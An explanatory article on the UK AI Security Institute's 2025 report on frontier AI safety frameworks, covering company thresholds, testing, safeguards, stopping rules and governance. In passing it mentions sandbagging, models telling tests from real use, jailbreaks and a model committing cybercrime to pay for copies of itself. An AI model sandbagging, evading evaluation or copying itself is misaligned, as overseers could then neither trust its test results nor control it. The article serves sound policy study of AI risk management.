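# Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report

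## What the report is and the promise behind it

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will identify, assess and manage severe risks from its most capable AI models. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones at a given time. In February 2025 three researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a 38-page summary of what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write an effective framework. The institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain launched it in November 2023 as the first state-backed organisation devoted to AI safety.

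The guide grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Only a few had already written one.

### If this capability, then those safeguards

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024), a primer whose author had helped develop the idea a year earlier, describes its general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development until they are. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as blocking harmful requests or protecting the model from theft.

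The primer works through one case in detail, the worry that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, which a model reaches when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the company may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, the company would probably have to pause development once warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

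Each condition deals with a separate weakness. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Someone who has the model's weights can undo the refusal training, so even a model that no user could jailbreak would still be dangerous if its weights were stolen.

Developers need a way to test whether the "if" half of the promise has been met. They can't test it directly, because that would mean giving novices a model and some basic equipment and waiting to see whether they built a weapon. Instead, developers mostly set the model easier tasks, such as questions on chemistry and biology, and argue that a model that does badly on those must be well short of the tripwire.

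Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them late or never can agree on the same if-then commitment, since the second group expects it to require little beyond running tests. But a great deal then depends on the details, because two companies can adopt the same wording and mean quite different things by a dangerous capability or an adequate safeguard.

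By September 2024, three companies had published fairly detailed safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company would grade models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk and release only those that scored medium or below after mitigation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out "AI safety levels" with stricter measures at each step up, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed "Critical Capability Levels" and a range of possible mitigations, but the company would decide case by case which mitigation to apply at each level.

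According to *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, every framework at the time included a commitment to act, such as by restricting development and release, if a model crosses a risk threshold and the company has no effective safeguards to bring the risk back down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frameworks that still have much in common. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but they differ in how they define thresholds and how often the companies test.

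### The eight commitments

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to follow this practice, which had been limited to a few. The British and South Korean governments announced the promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the signatories. Ten were North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. The other six were Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

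The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it in full. A condensed version follows.

| Outcome | No. | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Take account of capabilities, context and how well mitigations work, and consider outside evaluations. |
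| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Monitor how close a model is to them. Explain how the company chose them and give examples. |
| | III | Explain how the company will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. |
| | IV | Set out what happens when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. Continue only if the residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below it. In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model at all. |
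| | V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this. Contribute to, and take into account, emerging best practice, international standards and the science. |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources. |
| 3. Be transparent to outsiders | VII | Tell the public how the company is implementing I–VI, except where that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Share more with trusted actors, including the home government. |
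| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. |

The most important paragraphs of the Seoul text, II to IV, again take the if-then form. Their trigger is a level of risk that the company considers intolerable, rather than a capability as in the Carnegie primer. Signatories may define that level through capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards, the setting of use or something else, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it.

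The commitments leave companies a lot of room. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and a company that involves no outsiders could satisfy paragraph VIII by admitting it. Signatories may also change their approach to any of the three outcomes as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. Paragraph IV is still a strong commitment, because a company promises not to build a product at all under conditions it must write down beforehand, and outsiders can later hold the company to that promise.

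When the commitments were announced, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. For that to happen, someone had to work out what a good framework looked like, because the Seoul text only outlines one.

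### From Seoul to Paris

The UK government next announced a conference for the people writing frameworks, in *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (September 2024). The institute would run the conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November with the Centre for the Governance of AI. About 100 people from signatory companies and research organisations were to attend, by invitation only.

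The AI Security Institute published the call for submissions in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. The call follows the Seoul commitments almost paragraph by paragraph and shows much of what remained unsettled. The organisers asked how current evaluations, the tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, might fail to identify risks, and how their results should feed into a wider assessment. They also asked how anyone could validate thresholds, whether thresholds should depend on capabilities alone, and who should set them and why. The security questions covered the danger of someone copying a model out of the company, which models warrant which level of protection, and what the protection costs. The organisers also wanted to know what other industries could teach AI companies about internal governance, and what companies should disclose to the public, only to selected groups,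 or only to governments.

One item in the call was about what help companies would need if they had not yet produced a frontier system or a framework. Some of the promises made in Seoul were evidently about models that did not exist yet. In general, the call's questions were about the basic design of a framework, which the organisers still regarded as open when they began asking for submissions in September, four months after the signing and less than five months before the deadline.

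Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson submitted their paper to the preprint server arXiv on 5 February 2025. Two days later, on a Friday, the list of signatories grew from sixteen to twenty. MLex (2025) reported that the new signatories were the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu.ai had been the only Chinese company on the original list. The deadline for publishing a framework was the summit that opened the following Monday.

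The AI Security Institute also dates its announcement of the paper to that Monday, 10 February. In the announcement, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues described the paper as an overview of emerging practices for developers. They paired it with a second paper, on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. They also said that more than eleven frameworks were already public.

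The summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, gave the subject little attention. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its focus to innovation and economic opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says the participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on company safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city. So governments did not examine the results at the summit, which had been the companies' deadline.

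On 14 February the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Earlier documents use the old name.

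### What kind of document it is

The paper has three parts, which the authors call the core areas of a safety framework: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. These match the Seoul commitments fairly well. The first area covers paragraphs I and II, the second covers III and IV, and governance covers the accountability and transparency provisions in VI to VIII. Within each area the authors identify "emerging practices", meaning practices that look promising and are gaining recognition among experts but are not yet settled. The authors drew on the frameworks that companies had published so far, risk management literature and standards, the institute's internal research, and the commitments themselves.

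A practice may count as emerging because several companies already follow it, or because researchers have argued for it and others agree. Neither is evidence that the practice works. There was little such evidence because the models were so new, and the authors claim to offer only an overview of work to date and "a starting point for further discussion and innovation".

The paper does not assess how well the companies kept their Seoul promise. Its authors submitted it five days before the deadline, when some frameworks had yet to appear and four of the eventual signatories had not signed. An audit would also need evidence of what each company does, to compare with what it said it would do. The paper does not rank the companies either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does so by scoring twelve frameworks against a long list of criteria. Nor is the paper a formal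 standard, which would set requirements that a company can meet or fail to meet. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo that Bucknall also co-wrote, compares frameworks and standards as separate instruments for managing risk.

Still, the paper has some standing. In paragraph V, the signatories promised to take emerging best practice into account, and a government institute's summary of emerging practices is an obvious place to look for it. A company that ignores the paper breaks no rule, but people can fairly ask why. The paper's timing limited its influence on first drafts of the frameworks, but it had a better chance of influencing revisions. Several developers did update their frameworks during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though that does not show that the paper prompted the updates.

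The paper also had a British predecessor, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit. In it, the government offered leading companies a "potential menu" of nine processes, which it said were not mandatory. These ranged from testing models and securing their weights to labelling AI-generated content and auditing training data. The first, "responsible capability scaling", was the if-then idea under another name. Buhl and colleagues focused on the kind of document that this first process implies, which signatories of the Seoul commitments had since promised to produce.

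The AI Security Institute returned to the subject on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out its own view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

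## Assessing risk and setting thresholds

Buhl and colleagues put risk identification and assessment first among the three areas of a safety framework, and the other two depend on it. A company can't choose sensible safeguards until it knows which dangers it is guarding against and how close its models are to creating them. In the Seoul commitments and the published frameworks, the company picks the risks it will track, works out how a model could cause each one, sets thresholds, tests the model and compares the results with the thresholds.

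METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a convenient guide to the published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks it knew of in December 2025. It checked each for nine elements, such as capability thresholds or rules on how often to test, and quoted the relevant passages. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so one vague sentence about thresholds counts as much as a detailed page.

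### Choosing the risks

Companies deal with most of the harms AI products can do through their ordinary policies, and frameworks cover a narrower set. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), frameworks are especially valuable where the harm to public safety could be severe and where the model adds to the danger, instead of just replacing tools that work about as well. The second condition rules out many cases. For example, a chatbot that repeats what any search engine will show adds little risk, even when the subject is alarming.

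Safety frameworks share a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Within these areas, METR found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The concern about automated research is that models could speed up AI development until people can no longer oversee it properly.

Beyond that core, companies include different risks. Google DeepMind includes models that manipulate people on a large scale. Magic includes a model that commits cybercrime to pay for copies of itself. Cohere's list is closer to everyday product safety and includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

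Companies find it harder to decide what to do about a risk that nobody can yet measure well, and they can acknowledge one for years without promising any particular response. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories", which it thinks need more work before it can track them formally. They include nuclear and radiological threats and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Similarly, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold for a later version. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the category without setting a threshold. Anthropic still tests its models for this ability. In the same month as version 3.0, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)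 described growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks.

### Building a threat model

Once a company has chosen a risk, it needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm with an AI system and by what steps. In its guidance on cyber misuse, the Frontier Model Forum recommends detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The company then looks for the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a lot from it.

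Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro by studying several past high-impact cyberattacks. Its researchers worked with specialists to estimate what each step cost, and asked how much foreseeable AI advances could reduce those costs.

An attacker usually has to get through every stage, so Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In an invented example, an attack with five stages and a 50% chance at each succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the attack succeeds about a third of the time. But if one stage has a 1% chance and AI doesn't help with it, the whole attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however much AI helps with the others. A model can therefore help with most stages and add little danger, then become much more dangerous once it can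 help with the remaining one.

Developers can use threat models to set thresholds. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. If the analysts fail to foresee a path, a model could become able to follow it without reaching any critical level.

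### Capability, risk or outcome

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The main argument for this approach, given in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that capabilities are more directly linked to the hazard than the computing power behind a model, and are easier to measure than risk. A company can set the model a task and see whether it succeeds.

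But capabilities are an indirect measure of risk, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The harm a model could cause also depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it. The same hacking ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few vetted customers can use. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that many frameworks do not explicitly connect the capabilities they list to real-world effects.

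A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify how likely it must be.

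Likelihood is the difficult part, as Anterola and colleagues show by attempting an estimate for cyberattacks. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences:

added harm = Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

Here, 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. A further adjustment accounts for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own servers counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and downloadable weights possibly as more than 1.

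The formula is simple, but there is little data to put into it. The authors use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly harm from cybercrime without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The authors chose the attack volumes, success rates and release adjustments themselves, and present them as illustrations. They found too little evidence to support a figure for biological weapons.

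Still, a company can use rough risk estimates to decide where to set a capability threshold, and then test for the capability. Anterola and colleagues recommend using their cyber estimates this way, not to decide on releases. This seems the most sensible compromise, because the threshold remains testable and outsiders can dispute the reasons for where it is set.

Meta uses outcome-based thresholds, which start from a catastrophic outcome, such as an automated break-in to a corporate network protected by best security practice. Meta describes scenarios that would lead to each outcome and assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in this approach for abilities that have both good and bad uses, since the company can test against a lasting scenario instead of treating the ability itself as the problem. The word "uniquely" is awkward,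 though, because if a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables the scenario.

In practice the types of threshold overlap. Google DeepMind calls its critical levels capability thresholds, but its September 2025 cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so Anterola and colleagues classify it as outcome-based. They note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

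Automated AI research is unusual because a company can observe the outcome in its own research. Google DeepMind may use information about how much its research has sped up, alongside tests of the model. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a speedup, sustained for several months, in which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, meaning that the model will have had the ability for a while by the time the company sees the speedup.

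### Where the frameworks agree and differ

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds. The exceptions are those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commits signatories to measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all set a threshold for models that help relatively unskilled or poorly resourced people with biological weapons, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, so the added help from a given model shrinks even if the total danger grows.

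The number of levels differs too. Amazon has one critical threshold for each risk, OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones, for significant risks that may appear earlier.

Most companies describe their thresholds in words. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful uplift". xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores in the versions of their frameworks that METR quoted in December 2025.

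xAI's main limit for biology and chemistry is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. This measures how the model behaves and leaves open what it knows. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it nearly always refused to share it, and someone who stole the weights could then remove the refusals. xAI also has a limit on dishonesty, which it tests by comparing a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. The model must be dishonest less than half the time. That is a precise limit but hardly a demanding one.

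If a Magic model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before much further development. Magic describes the dangers mostly in words, with some figures, such as a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A benchmark score is a reasonable trigger for further testing at a small company that is not yet at the frontier, because it takes few resources to check, but it is less convincing as the final measure of danger.

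### Testing, and when to test again

Testers can easily underestimate a model's abilities. If the model refuses to answer, they learn little about what it could do after a jailbreak. OpenAI says it therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, using the best available "scaffolds" (software that gives a model tools and helps it work through long tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may find better techniques later. By METR's count, seven of the twelve frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full abilities.

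When Buhl and colleagues at the institute announced their paper, they listed several unsolved problems, including how far anyone can rely on capability tests, whether developers are drawing out models' abilities correctly, and whether future models might deliberately underperform. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could more often tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

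Companies also have to decide how often to test. Nine of the twelve frameworks cover this. They are not quite the same ones that have capability thresholds, because Naver's covers testing frequency and xAI's does not. The table shows the rules METR quoted, except Google DeepMind's, which come from its April 2026 framework.

| Company | When it tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of accumulated improvements |
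| Microsoft | During and after initial training, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates to a deployed model |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Before the first external release of a new model, and again after gains that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk |

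Anthropic's entry is out of date as a guide to its present policy, since METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

A model that is just below a threshold today might cross it in two months, and the company might not find out until the next test. The usual solution is a safety buffer, which means setting an alert far enough below the threshold that a model which doesn't set it off is unlikely to reach the threshold before the next test. The size of the buffer depends on the time between tests and on how fast models are improving. If either doubles, the buffer has to roughly double. Bengio and colleagues find that companies differ in the buffers they leave.

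An alert set below a threshold only works if abilities improve fairly smoothly, because a sudden jump could take a model past both at once. Under its current framework, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert if models are improving too fast for the buffer between the two. It may also update an alert that a model has already set off, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but the company making that judgment also wants to release the model.

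### Gemini 2.5 Pro sets off an alert

In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google DeepMind's leading model, triggered an alert for its cyberattack capabilities but did not reach the critical level. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives enough detail to follow most of the assessment process.

A model reached the critical level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it could help enough with high-impact attacks to reduce their overall cost at least tenfold. The company's testers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to hack into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their older set was no longer very informative. The model solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and only 1 of 13 hard ones, much like its predecessor. Those challenges also tested whether a model could attack on its own, and a model that fails at that could still save a human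 attacker a lot of work.

So the researchers built a second benchmark. They started from a representative set of real attacks and identified four skills the attackers needed: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. They matched 48 challenges from an outside supplier to those skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones, which were at the level of an experienced professional.

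A challenge counted as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 30 to 50 attempts. This generous scoring is reasonable for an early warning, which should err on the side of coming too soon. But it complicates the comparison with earlier models, which had only 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge.

Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level because it struggled with many of the hard challenges, which were the most like real attacks. But the results were above the alert threshold, and the company thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. It therefore planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up work on mitigations. The buffer gave the company time to prepare safeguards before it judged that it needed them.

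The report gives the scores but no figure for the cyber alert or the critical level, so an outsider can't use it to check that assessment. Poor reporting is common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

Where the company sets the alert also matters a great deal. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human experts' solutions, but this did not trigger an alert. Google DeepMind had set that alert above human performance because the tasks were short and needed little context, and it expected AI to match people on them early. The company had no dedicated test for whether the model was speeding up AI research as a whole, and inferred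 from the other results that the answer was "likely no".

A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document. This doesn't clearly show that the 2025 buffer was comfortably wide, because Google DeepMind had changed the definition in between. In September 2025 it replaced the tenfold fall in costs with the wording about expected harm "at severe scale", which is closer to what matters but harder for outsiders to check.

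## Safeguards, stopping rules and accountability

A company whose model is close to a threshold has to decide which safeguards are enough and what to do if it can't get them ready in time. These decisions fall under mitigation and governance, the two remaining areas that Buhl and colleagues identify, and nearly every company covers both. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve published frameworks included safeguards on use, accountability measures and plans for revision, and that all but Naver's included protection for model weights. However, some of these clauses contain very little detail.

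### Safeguards on use

Companies protect a model with layers of safeguards, since any single one will sometimes fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a model with High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the main safeguards were training the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer only the safe part, running classifiers (programs that flag suspicious content) in real time, acting against abusive users' accounts, and using identifiers to trace misuse through other companies' software. A user who tricks the model still has to get past the classifiers and may lose their account.

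The stronger frameworks set a standard that safeguards must meet without prescribing which ones to use. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable. OpenAI lists the plausible routes to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure them and how well they must perform. Microsoft reassesses the risk with the safeguards in place and aims for a rating of medium or lower.

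Other companies describe what they do without saying how well it has to work. Cohere lists blocklists, classifiers and human review. In the version of its framework that METR quoted, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy against cyber misuse, because outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. To prevent deception, xAI trains its models to be honest and uses the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, to tell them not to deceive users. Such a prompt is weak protection against a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions.

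### Protecting the weights

None of these safeguards would work if someone stole the model's weights, so companies also promise to secure the weights. They tend to define the level of security by the kind of attacker it should keep out.

Google DeepMind uses security levels based on work by RAND, an American research organisation, in which higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. It recommends level 2 for models that reach its first critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends level 4, but says the whole field must adopt that level. The Future of Life Institute points out that the framework doesn't specify the measures behind the levels. Google DeepMind says this is because it expects the measures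 to change a lot. This is reasonable, since a fixed list would soon be out of date, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework covered threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and broad state hacking campaigns, but not from states using novel attacks. G42's highest security level is meant to resist even state-backed attempts to steal models. For models with critical risk, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, which would slow the copying of very large files. It admits that security at this level needs more work.

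Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Read literally, this wording lets cost limit security where theft would do the most harm. Nvidia promises little more than "rigorous security protocols" and initially limited access. METR counts both companies, like Anthropic, as having security for model weights.

### Making the case that a system is safe

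Someone then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a particular model. In *Safety Cases*, the companion paper to the report, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the institute propose doing this with a safety case, which they argue can help show decision-makers that a system is safe and help companies carry out the Seoul commitments. The safety case applies the general rules in a company's framework to one system.

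A safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to offer the public a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon.

- **Claim:** novices cannot reliably get this coaching from the released product.
- **Evidence:** experts with a large cash prize on offer spent two months trying to get it and obtained only fragments, and the company's monitoring caught most of their attempts.
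- **Argument:** novices are less skilled than the experts and would need help over many weeks, so the safeguards would stop them before they had enough.

Setting the argument out like this makes its weak points easier to find. It depends on novices having to find their own way around the safeguards. If an expert posts a working jailbreak online, novices can copy it, so the company needs further evidence that it would notice and fix the problem in time.

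Buhl and colleagues suggest a process in which the writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for faults. The red team either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Staff can keep using the safety case after release. If someone posts a jailbreak on social media, for instance, they can check whether the safety case allowed for that and whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient.

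Safety cases are still an immature method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that developers could already write rudimentary ones from existing frameworks, but would probably need significant research breakthroughs to write them for future systems. Buhl and colleagues said in February 2025 that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier AI is safe, including how to word the main claim and how to measure confidence in an argument. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, sees limitations in how alignment researchers have approached safety cases and draws on established methods from safety assurance, the discipline of justifying that systems are safe.

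Google DeepMind already requires a safety case before releasing a model that reaches a critical level. For models that reach one of the levels for AI research, it also requires one before large-scale internal use. But the safeguards only have to reduce the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level", which makes the safety case's claim rather loose when it should be precise.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* calls on companies to give numerical estimates of the chance that they will fail to foresee, detect or mitigate a dangerous capability, and of the risk that remains after all their safeguards. MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, reviewed five frameworks and found almost no attempts to do this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to explore ways of turning safeguard tests into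 estimates of residual risk. These estimates would be very rough, as they were for cyberattacks. But companies promised in Seoul to keep residual risk below a threshold, and without some estimate it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether they had.

### When the safeguards fall short

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. The Frontier Model Forum had once found a commitment to act in every framework, but this is no longer true because Cohere's has neither condition.

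Withdrawing a model stops the public from using it, and pausing development stops the company from making it more capable. A thief could still steal the model's weights in either case, so the strictest rule is to delete them. The table shows the range of rules in the versions METR quoted.

| Company | What it does if safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Tries interim measures first. If those fail, withdraws the model or, if the problem is security, deletes the weights. Pauses training of equally capable models until security is sufficient. |
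| Microsoft | Pauses development and deployment until mitigations catch up with the risk |
| G42 | Restricts deployment if safeguards on use fall short, and pauses further development if security does |
| Meta | Does not release a high-risk model, and stops developing a critical-risk model that it cannot make safe |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
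| Amazon | Does not deploy the model until it has added adequate safeguards |
| Magic | Delays or pauses development "in the worst case" |
| Nvidia | Has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" |

Nvidia's clause has no trigger, because the company decides when a pause is necessary. Google DeepMind counts as having both kinds of stopping rule, but the passages METR quotes give examples of when a model's risk is acceptable, such as when its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. The company could therefore go ahead with less security than it recommends, on the grounds that its competitors have no more.

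A stopping rule can also allow the company to reconsider. If a Meta model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, the company pauses development and investigates whether anything else would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds such a barrier, it updates the scenario and reassesses the model. This is sensible if the original scenario was too simple, but the company has a strong interest in finding a reason to continue.

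### Who decides and who checks

In most frameworks, senior executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model. They may accept the remaining risk even if the group concludes that the safeguards are inadequate. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to its chief scientist. Naver gives the final say to its board or the board's risk committee, which is further from the people building the product.

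The people who decide whether to stop also bear the cost of stopping. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that developers need internal auditors to check whether they are keeping their own commitments, because pausing is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. Microsoft says its framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework let staff report violations anonymously and promised an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether the company had followed its procedures but would not judge whether the results were safe.

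Outsiders mostly see what companies choose to show them. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. It will bring in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety and sharing would help make AI safer. xAI "may" notify the police of an imminent threat. Anthropic was firmer in version 2.2 of its framework, promising to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than the company's basic protections.

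Every framework also allows for its own revision. Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon review their frameworks at least once a year. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the board had to approve changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer reviews changes before the company adopts them.

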